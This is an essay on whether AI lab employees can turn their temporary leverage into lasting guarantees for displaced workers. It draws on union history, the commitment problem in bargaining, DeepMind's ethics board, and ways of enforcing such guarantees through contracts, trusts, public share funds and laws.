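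Ordinary technology workers seem to be further left. Political scientists Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling compared them with employees in every other American sector. Selling reported in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Unique values among workers in tech* that only people in arts and entertainment were more liberal, and that no sector was more hostile to the establishment. Technology also had the fourth-largest political gap between leaders and employees among 18 sectors. Tech workers' support for Bernie Sanders in 2020 was unusually strong, according to the institute's *Why AI is so alert to racism*. Sanders campaigned for much stronger unions, which most of the founders in the 2017 survey would have disliked.

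| Group | Relevant finding | How far from lab employees |
|---|---|---|
| Technology founders and chief executives, 2017 | For redistribution, against unions and most regulation | Far: they face unions as employers, and answered before the AI boom |
| Stanford computer science students, 2018 | Liberal, but cooler towards regulation | Closer: some will have joined labs since, though they had no shares or careers to protect |
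| American technology workers | Left-liberal and anti-establishment | Fairly close in occupation, but most earn far less and do not build frontier models |
| Anthropic staff, 2026 | Expect AI to do most of their work and unemployment to rise | The group itself, but at one lab and on expectations only |

All of this evidence has gaps, and some of it is old. Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers behind the founder survey, later conjectured in Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* that technology elites had moved right on other issues too, but he had no survey evidence for this. Technology workers outside the United States tend to share their American colleagues' views on cultural questions but not on economic ones, so the American results may not apply to DeepMind's staff in London.

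If lab employees resemble the founders, they would be easier to recruit for a tax on AI profits than for a law restricting layoffs. They might help displaced workers financially while opposing the unions that represent them. If they resemble ordinary technology workers, they might support both. Researchers could settle this by surveying lab staff on what share of their equity they would give up, or whether they would join a strike, for a specific measure to help displaced workers.

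### Contractors who rate AI output

AI may displace some of the contractors who help lab employees train models. These include raters, who judge whether search results and chatbot answers are accurate and helpful. Raters earn much less than the engineers.

Google's employees have sometimes supported its contractors. In April 2019, Google cut short most of the contracts of a team that wrote lines for Google Assistant, its voice assistant, and more than 900 employees signed a letter about the team. That month Google promised that many American contractors would get at least $15 an hour and health insurance. The signers risked little, but they had asked for something that would benefit other people.

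The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google employees started in January 2021, comes closer to an alliance. It admits both employees and contractors and charges dues of 1% of pay, so an engineer who earns $300,000 pays $3,000 a year and a rater who earns $25,000 pays $250. If the union spends the engineer's dues on a campaign for raters, the engineer is paying for someone else's demand.

With help from the union and its engineers' dues, raters at a firm called Appen won their first significant raise in January 2023, from about $10 an hour to more than $14. But they had no protection when Google ended its contract with Appen a year later, and the union estimated that at least 2,000 people lost their work on Google's products.

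In September 2025 WIRED reported that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had laid off more than 200 people who evaluated Google's AI. Some of them believed GlobalLogic was using their ratings to train an AI system to replace them. Researchers working on Gemini could have refused to use automated ratings until Google found the raters other work. There is no public sign that they did, or that the raters asked them to.

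Lab employees would seem more likely to strike for these raters than for other workers, because both groups help build the same models for the same company. But the raters have a different legal employer and rarely work in the same offices as lab employees. The union has also recruited only a small fraction of Google's staff, so it could not promise the raters that many researchers would stop work.

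### Engineers and factory workers at Lucas Aerospace

In the 1970s, engineers and manual workers at the British company Lucas Aerospace managed to make a joint demand. The company made aircraft components, about half of them for the military, and was cutting thousands of jobs. Shop stewards (workplace union representatives) from 13 unions and 17 factories had already formed a company-wide committee. In January 1976 they published an alternative plan, which proposed about 150 products that could preserve jobs by making better use of everyone's skills.

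The stewards wrote to about 180 outside experts for ideas, but only a few gave useful answers. They then sent questionnaires to their own members. The proposals included heat pumps, kidney machines, hybrid engines and a vehicle that could run on both roads and rails. Designers and engineers could work out whether a product was feasible, and machinists knew which equipment a factory had and what people could make with it.

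Management refused to negotiate over the plan, and neither the Labour government nor the national union leaders forced it to. The stewards did resist some redundancies, and outside groups built a few prototypes. Lucas dismissed Mike Cooley, an engineer and one of the plan's main organisers, in 1981.

The conditions for an alliance were unusually good. One company threatened both groups' jobs at the same time, they worked in the same factories, and they had a committee that could speak for both. Lab employees and the people their products displace usually lack all three. The stewards also had no legal right to bargain over what the company made, just as DeepMind's staff have none to bargain over military contracts.

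Contractors and lab employees could still copy the method. Researchers know what a model will soon be able to do, and claims processors know which of their tasks would cause harm if an AI did them badly. Together they could propose products that make claims processors more useful instead of replacing them. But an insurer would adopt such a product only if it was worth more than the wages full automation would save, or if a law or union contract required it.

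### Skilled workers who kept others out

Skilled workers have often protected themselves in ways that hurt other workers. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, a British union founded in 1851, admitted only men with an apprenticeship or long experience in the trade. It charged a shilling a week, which few labourers could afford. Its members earned good wages because few people could do their work, so they had a reason to keep labourers from doing it.

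Friedrich Engels wrote in 1885 that well-paid skilled workers had become an aristocracy within the working class. Lenin later argued that companies in rich countries used part of their profits from empire to bribe this "labour aristocracy" into moderation. In 1954 the historian Eric Hobsbawm defended a more careful version, based on the group's higher wages, steadier employment and social closeness to the lower middle class. Another historian, Henry Pelling, replied in 1968 that better-paid workers were often more militant than poorer ones.

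Lenin's argument fits some lab employees more directly than it fitted Victorian engineers, because these employees own shares in companies that expect to profit from replacing labour. Their pay could align them with their employers even if it is not a deliberate bribe. But Pelling's objection applies to them too, since much of the organised protest in the technology industry has come from well-paid people, who can better afford to take risks.

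A threat to skilled jobs does not necessarily unite skilled and unskilled workers. During the First World War, British employers gave parts of craftsmen's jobs to less skilled workers, many of them women. Some shop stewards responded by trying to organise every grade of worker. But in May 1917 about 200,000 engineering workers went on strike, largely to keep craftsmen's exemption from military service and to stop employers from dividing up craftsmen's jobs in civilian production too. AI researchers whose own jobs are at risk might similarly demand job guarantees only for themselves.

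In the London dock strike of 1889, stevedores, skilled men who loaded ships and had their own unions, stopped work to support casual dockers who wanted sixpence an hour. Employers could not easily replace the stevedores, so their support helped close the port, and the dockers won after about five weeks. The stevedores gave up wages for a demand that was not mainly their own, as lab researchers would have to if they went on strike for displaced workers. But the stevedores worked on the same waterfront as the dockers and saw how they lived.

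### Giving money instead

Lab employees who do not want to strike for displaced workers could give them money. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which were worth about $19.9 billion each at the time of the listing. Together, their donations would come to about $111 billion. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay that Anthropic's staff had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had promised to match their donations.

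These sums are enormous for charity but modest compared with lost wages. If AI displaced a million people who each earned $70,000 a year, replacing their wages would cost $70 billion a year. The founders' $111 billion would cover that for about 19 months. If a foundation instead invested the money and spent 5% of it each year, it could give each person about $5,600 a year.

The founders have pledged the money to philanthropy in general, and displaced workers may get little of it. A donor who wants to do the most good might reasonably fund malaria prevention in poor countries instead of supporting laid-off American accountants. Others may prefer to pay for AI safety research. Under American law, donors can also put shares into a donor-advised fund, claim the tax deduction immediately and take as long as they like to choose a charity.

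Donors decide who gets help, how much and when. People who lost their jobs to AI would have to apply for it, and couldn't object if donors changed their priorities. Amodei wrote that those leading the AI boom should be "willing to give away both their wealth and their power", but the founders' pledge covers only their wealth.

A donor who wanted to give up power as well as money could let a board elected by displaced workers, or appointed by their unions, decide how to spend the donation. People who think like the founders in the 2017 survey might find that hard to accept. Those founders supported taxes to help the poor, but they preferred privately run programmes to government ones and wanted unions to have less influence.

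Political donations could do more than charity if they led to new taxes or benefits. Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics* reports that employees of Meta, Alphabet and Apple overwhelmingly supported Democrats in 2024, though their chief executives later appeared with Donald Trump at his inauguration. Employees do not usually follow their employer's lead. *How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions* (Stuckatz, 2021) found that only 16.7% of employees' donations at 12,737 American public companies from 2003 to 2018 went to candidates whom the employer's political committee also supported.

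In the 2026 midterms, the best-known political donations from the AI industry came from companies, investors and executives. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a group that opposes many state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards. The two groups disagreed mainly about how to regulate AI, not about how to help people who lose jobs to it. Nobody seems to have published how much ordinary lab employees gave, or how much of that went to candidates with plans for displaced workers.

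The rules also favour the richest employees. Federal law let each person give a candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election in 2026, so a thousand lab employees could have given one candidate at most $7 million. One early hire with $100 million in shares could have given the same amount to a super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates.

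Displaced workers have no control over these donations either, but they can vote for or against the candidates who receive them. If those candidates won and taxed AI profits to support displaced workers, the payments would depend on later legislatures keeping the tax, rather than on donors staying interested or lab employees keeping their leverage.

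## Can temporary leverage buy lasting guarantees?

Lab employees could use their leverage to win promises about what happens after AI takes over their work, but they may have no way to make the lab keep those promises when they fall due. New York's elevator operators once had this kind of leverage. At the end of the Second World War, they could paralyse the city by stopping work, according to the historian Joshua Freeman in *Working-Class New York* (2000). Between 1950 and 1970, passenger-operated elevators cut the number of operators from over 24,000 to about 11,000. The operators' union won severance pay, pensions and retraining for some operators but could not save the jobs.

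### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when a promise is hard to believe because whoever makes it will later be able to break it with few consequences. Political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses the idea to explain why two states sometimes fight when both would do better with a deal.

Suppose two states share land that yields 100 a year. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance from next year on. The rising state could let it have everything this year, but from next year the declining state would have to settle for about 20 a year. Over ten years, peace would give the declining state at most 280, while war now would give it an expected 700, minus the cost of fighting. If war would cost each side 100, both would prefer to split the land 65 to 35 permanently, with the larger share going to the declining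 state. But nothing would stop the rising state from demanding more next year, so the declining state attacks now.

This can happen even if neither state is greedy or mistaken about the other. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. An outside power that could enforce the split would solve the problem. The rising state could also solve it by giving up some of the sources of its new strength.

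Even a small concession can weaken the side that makes it in later bargaining. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Researchers who teach AI agents to make decisions for them are in a similar position, because everything the agents learn makes it easier for the lab to refuse the researchers' next demand.

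In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson apply similar reasoning to the nineteenth century, when rich elites gave the vote to poorer people who would then tax them. In their model, the poor can threaten revolution only at certain times. The elite could offer them money, but everyone knows the payments would stop when the danger passed. The vote lets the poor set taxes themselves, even when they can no longer threaten revolution.

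The model also implies that people who can often threaten a revolution are less likely to get the vote, because the elite has to keep paying them, which makes its promise of money believable. Lab employees may be in this position while their skills are scarce. They can bargain for a raise every year, so they have little reason to demand anything permanent until they see their leverage ending. Acemoglu and Robinson published a correction in 2018 to the proposition on when each outcome occurs, so the exact conditions in the original paper are not reliable. The argument that promises are hard to believe when a threat is temporary doesn't depend on them.

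### A promise worth breaking

Suppose staff can make their lab lose 60 by walking out today, but only 5 by walking out tomorrow, when AI will do most of their work. The lab promises that if they stay at work today, it will make a concession tomorrow that leaves it 20 worse off. The lab has reason to offer this because it avoids losing 60. But tomorrow it will lose 20 if it keeps the promise and only 5 if it breaks it, so it will be 15 better off breaking it.

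Staff who foresee this will reject the promise, and they may strike today even though both sides would have preferred the deal. To make the promise believable, a court, regulator or other outside party has to add a penalty of more than 15, after accounting for the chance that it is never imposed. If a court would impose a penalty of 25 but staff have only a 50% chance of winning the case, the lab expects to lose 12.5 and still breaks its promise.

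Damage to the lab's reputation counts towards the penalty, but a lab that no longer needs to recruit has less reason to care what recruits think. The temptation to break its word can also grow as the technology becomes more valuable. If honoring the concession comes to mean giving up 100 instead of 20, the lab gains 95 by reneging, and even a certain penalty of 25 is far too small to deter it.

Staff could avoid the problem by demanding payment now, since the lab would rather pay 20 than lose 60. This works for money, but if staff want the lab to behave well with a model it has not yet built, the lab cannot deliver that until the model exists.

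### What the dockers sold in 1960

Dockers on the American Pacific coast sold their control over their work before mechanization could end it. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes crews of eight in which four men often worked while the other four drank coffee and played cards. The dockers had also struck repeatedly to limit each hoisted load to 2,100 pounds. By 1957, leaders of their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had decided they could not hold off machinery forever.

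ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* (1960) sets out terms that let employers bring in labour-saving machinery and use smaller crews. In return, they would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund would pay for benefits such as early retirement and guarantee dockers a minimum weekly pay if the new methods left them short of work.

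The guarantee had several limits. It covered only men who were fully registered at the time, which left out later recruits and the partially registered "B" men. It did not apply if work fell because trade was poor, and benefits would shrink if the fund ran short. Employers could withhold up to $13,650 from the fund for each day of a forbidden stoppage, so dockers who struck to defend the agreement would have reduced their own benefits fund. The agreement ended in July 1966.

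According to Carlsson, over a third of the dockers voted against it, and younger men were especially critical. The writer Eric Hoffer, then a docker, said that "this generation has no right to give away, or sell for money," conditions that earlier dockers had handed down.

The employers kept their side of the bargain. Trade boomed, partly because of the Vietnam War, and the fund still held $13 million in 1966. The union paid out most of it in $1,200 bonuses. The next contract raised retirement bonuses to $13,000 but dropped the pay guarantee. Carlsson estimates that the industry saved about $200 million under the first agreement, roughly seven times what it paid.

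The guarantee lasted less than six years, but the employers kept their freedom to mechanise. As late as 2019, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019), which represents the employers, cited the 1960 agreement when it defended modernisation at a Los Angeles terminal. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) reports that dockers handled 0.84 tons an hour in 1960 and 4.70 in 1977. Cargo nearly tripled over that period, but the hours they worked fell by half, from 23.8 million to 12.0 million.

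Dockers regained a pay guarantee after a 134-day strike in 1971 and 1972. It gave them 36 hours' pay a week, which employers funded through a charge on container cargo, though Carlsson says the final agreement differed little from the first offer. Lincoln Fairley, a former ILWU research director who had helped negotiate the 1960 deal, wrote in 1979 that the dockers' setback had been "only temporary", as quoted by Air Freight News. But the dockers could win a new guarantee because they could still close the ports, whereas lab employees whom AI had replaced could not strike to restore one that had lapsed.

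### Lifetime jobs for New York's typesetters

New York's newspaper typesetters had even more control over their work than the dockers. Freeman writes that even the foremen belonged to their union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, and that it could practically veto new machines. By 1974 the union was losing that power. History of Information reports that when the typesetters took action against the Daily News that May, its managers found they could print two million papers a day without them.

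The typesetters still won a contract from the News and the New York Times that gave about 1,800 regular employees and substitutes jobs for life. It also gave the publishers an unlimited right to automate, but they could reduce their staff only as people left, and they offered $2,500 to anyone who agreed to retire. Union members approved the deal by 1,009 votes to 41, according to TIME's *New York Goes Modern*. Four years later the Times stopped using its old typesetting machines.

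Publishers who could print without the typesetters probably promised them so much because they wanted to automate completely without another long strike. They also knew that the cost of the guarantees would fall as typesetters retired.

The contract did nothing for people who might have become typesetters later, and it weakened other newspaper workers. Freeman explains that automation let managers publish a paper even when most of its employees were on strike, which helped the News and the New York Post attack their unions two decades later.

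Courts enforced such guarantees long after publishers stopped needing typesetters. In 1981 an American appeals court fully enforced a lifetime guarantee at another newspaper, which had dismissed its printers after a merger. The New York contract also bound any buyer of the Daily News, and Robert Maxwell took on the guarantees when he bought the paper in 1991.

Maxwell died that year and the paper went bankrupt. Bankruptcy judge Tina Brozman found in *In Re Maxwell Newspapers, Inc* (1992) that the 167 remaining typesetters cost the paper $9.3 million a year. Even their union accepted that 108 people could do the work. No buyer would take on the guarantees, and all 1,850 employees would lose their jobs if the paper closed. The union offered to gradually reduce the typesetters' jobs to 40 in return for help with early retirement, but the buyer, Mortimer Zuckerman, wanted faster cuts.

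Brozman let the newspaper cancel the contract. District judge McKenna overruled her in *New York Typographical Union No. 6 v. Maxwell Newspapers, Inc* (1992) because the final offer had come on the eve of the hearing and had dropped the retirement terms. The Second Circuit sided with Brozman in *In Re Maxwell Newspapers, Inc* (1992). Its judges considered what a lifetime guarantee means if an employer need not honour it, and could answer only that "nothing is forever today". But they made the buyer keep his early-retirement offer open. His whole package was worth about $30 million and kept 80 typesetters at first, with the number later falling to 15.

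The promise at the Daily News held for 18 years, much longer than the dockers' guarantee, although the typesetters had far less power to strike. They had a contract with no early end date, and courts would enforce it until the company ran out of money.

### What lab employees lack

Both unions sold rights they already held, and Keesling describes the dockers' deal as a purchase of their "property rights" in the old working practices. Lab employees have no veto to sell, because no rule at a lab requires managers to ask engineers before an AI agent writes code or designs an experiment. They can offer to keep working, but the lab may need their work for only a few more years.

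The dockers and typesetters also had unions that could sign a contract and take the employer to arbitration or court. Few lab employees have such a union, though the DeepMind campaign could change that in London.

Dockers could also easily tell whether employers had kept their promises, because they knew on payday if money was missing. A promise to use AI responsibly is much vaguer. Employees would have to define responsible use for models that do not exist yet, and outsiders might be unable to check whether the lab had complied.

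A lifetime job would also be a strange request for lab employees to make. The typesetters' average age in 1992 was over 58, so the cost of their guarantees was already shrinking. Guaranteeing a job to a 30-year-old researcher on $1 million a year could cost a lab $35 million by the time the researcher turned 65. Many lab employees do not need the money, so they can bargain for guarantees that protect other people.

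### The ethics board that met once

DeepMind's founders tried to win such a guarantee when they sold the company to Google in 2014. Lovely, drawing on Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, reports that they turned down a Facebook offer that would have paid them twice as much, after Mark Zuckerberg refused to let an independent ethics board oversee DeepMind's technology. Google agreed that armed forces would never use the technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) DeepMind built.

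The founders were in an excellent position to bargain because two rich companies were competing for them, and they gave up a lot of money for these terms. The board, which included Google's co-founder Larry Page and the philosopher Toby Ord, met only once, in 2015. The promise about military use lasted about a decade. When Google dropped its public pledge on AI weapons in 2025, Demis Hassabis cited a more dangerous world and denied that the change was a compromise made to keep pursuing advanced AI.

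Google may not have broken the terms on the ethics board, because it could argue that DeepMind had not yet built the kind of AI the board was supposed to govern. The wording of those terms does not seem to be public. But the board had to keep meeting to be ready when it mattered, and after the sale nobody outside Google appears to have had the power to make sure it did. The founders could have complained, but they were now Google employees, and their attempt to break away in 2017 failed.

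The typesetters' guarantee lasted longer, even though they had less bargaining power in 1974 than DeepMind's founders had in 2014. If the publisher broke the agreement, each typesetter would lose a salary and their union would sue. DeepMind's ethics board was meant to benefit everyone, and no member of the public could sue if it did not meet.

### Who would enforce a guarantee?

The most important thing to ask about any guarantee is who will enforce it when the lab can manage without its staff.

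| Guarantee | Who enforces it then | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | A court, if someone with a right to sue does so | Bankruptcy can end it, and the parties can agree to change it |
| Board seat elected by employees | A director chosen by whoever still works there | Executives decide who that is |
| Works council | A court, where the law gives councils rights | Its rights may be only advisory |
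| Trust | Trustees | Investors may be able to end the trust |
| Reporting required by law | A regulator | It can reveal a danger without stopping it |
| Required human involvement in AI research | A regulator | Approval can become a formality |
| Shares held for the public | An independent fund with a shareholder's rights | It may have little control over the lab |

Board seats and works councils do worst on this test, although they would be useful while the lab still has a large staff. Once a lab has shrunk, the few employees who elect the director will be people the executives picked. One director out of seven can also be outvoted. Similarly, in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the franchise, giving the vote to only some of the poor has no value as a commitment if the new voters remain a minority.

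Laws on employee representation may stop applying as a lab automates. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must generally give them half the seats on the supervisory board, which oversees the managers. Companies with between 500 and 2,000 must give them a third, and most smaller ones need not give them any. If a German lab cut its staff to 400, its employees could lose their seats when representation mattered most. Employees could instead ask for a seat that former staff or an outside organisation would fill.

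Contract clauses are more useful if they can still be enforced after the employees have left. A good clause would name an outside body that could sue, define a breach that a judge could recognise, and specify what the lab would owe. "The lab will pay $500 million into a named fund if it releases a model without an outside safety test" is much easier to enforce than "the lab will put safety first". A court may still refuse to enforce a payment that looks like a punishment rather than compensation for a loss.

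Trustees get their authority from the company's legal documents, so they do not need the employees' leverage. Anthropic's trust can choose most of the board whether the company has 5,000 employees or 50. Automation might even strengthen a body like this. A board in charge of a lab that ran mostly on AI would have less to fear from a walkout than OpenAI's board had in 2023, provided it controlled the systems and the people who operated them. The arrangement could still fail if trustees became too friendly with executives or investors changed the rules.

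A fund that holds shares for the public avoids much of the commitment problem because the lab hands over the shares at the start. If a lab worth $1 trillion gave 2% of its shares to an independent fund for displaced workers, the fund would own $20 billion of stock. The lab could not simply take it back later, and the fund would gain if automation made the lab more valuable. But 2% of the votes would not let the fund stop a dangerous project, and it might not want to, since it would profit from the lab's success. The shares could also fall in value just as displaced workers needed the money.

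Governments have the strongest means of enforcing rules about a lab's conduct, since they can fine it or order it to stop. But a fine has to be large enough to deter the lab. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to report serious safety incidents, limits fines to $1 million per violation. A lab that expected to gain $15 million by hiding an incident would need other reasons to comply. Reports are also less reliable when few people inside the lab can check them.

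A law requiring AI labs to keep people involved in their research would go further, because the labs would still need them. This resembles Fearon's remedy, in which the rising side gives up some of its new strength. Freeman describes a small precedent from New York's subway, where transport workers threatened in 1961 to strike over a crewless train and won an agreement that a motorman would ride on it during the trial. The transit authority later found the savings disappointing and dropped the project.

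Such a rule would have to say how many people must take part, what they must understand, and what they can refuse. Otherwise a lab could comply by paying ten people to approve whatever its AI agents proposed. If the rule required too many people, it could create unnecessary jobs like those of the dockers who played cards, and the lab would either press the government to repeal it or move its research abroad.

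Employees cannot pass laws, but they can bargain over which laws their employer supports or opposes. They could refuse to start a major training run until the lab publicly supports a particular bill and stops paying lobbyists to oppose it. The lab would have to do most of this while it still needed the employees. It could reverse its position before the legislature voted, but once the bill became law, the lab would need more than the employees' consent to undo it.

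On this test, shares held by an independent fund are probably the best way to secure money for other people, and legislation is the best way to control what labs do. A contract or a trust could help until a law took effect. All of these would last longer than a promise that only the employees can enforce.

### Bargaining without a mandate

One objection is that nobody elected lab employees to negotiate for everyone else. They are a few thousand unusually well-paid people, most of them in a handful of cities, and their decisions could affect billions. The typesetters' vote of 1,009 to 41 was a clear mandate to bargain for the people who voted, but not for the young people who might have wanted those jobs later or the other newspaper workers whose strikes became less effective.

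Lab employees could make similar mistakes with better intentions. They might secure a safety rule that reflects their own fears about AI but neglects the concerns of people who lose their jobs. They might also choose a fund's trustees from people who think like them.

Bahat's Brookings essay offers a partial defence, arguing that employees hear more criticism than executives do, come from a wider range of backgrounds, and have less pride invested in past decisions. It also suggests that employees could insist that labs consult the people their products affect. Employees might therefore make better decisions than executives, but that would not give them a right to decide for the public.

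The objection that employees lack a public mandate also applies to the chief executive and the largest investors, who will usually decide these disputes if employees stay out, so it cannot justify leaving everything to them. Employees don't need a mandate to refuse work they think is wrong, even when an elected government wants it done, because they are deciding what to do with their own labour.

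The objection is much stronger when employees try to settle a public question themselves, such as how much unemployment is acceptable in exchange for faster medical research, than when they use their leverage to let other people decide. Employees who demand that a lab publish its safety tests give voters and regulators information without choosing a policy for them. If they win a fund for displaced workers, they can let those workers elect the people who run it.
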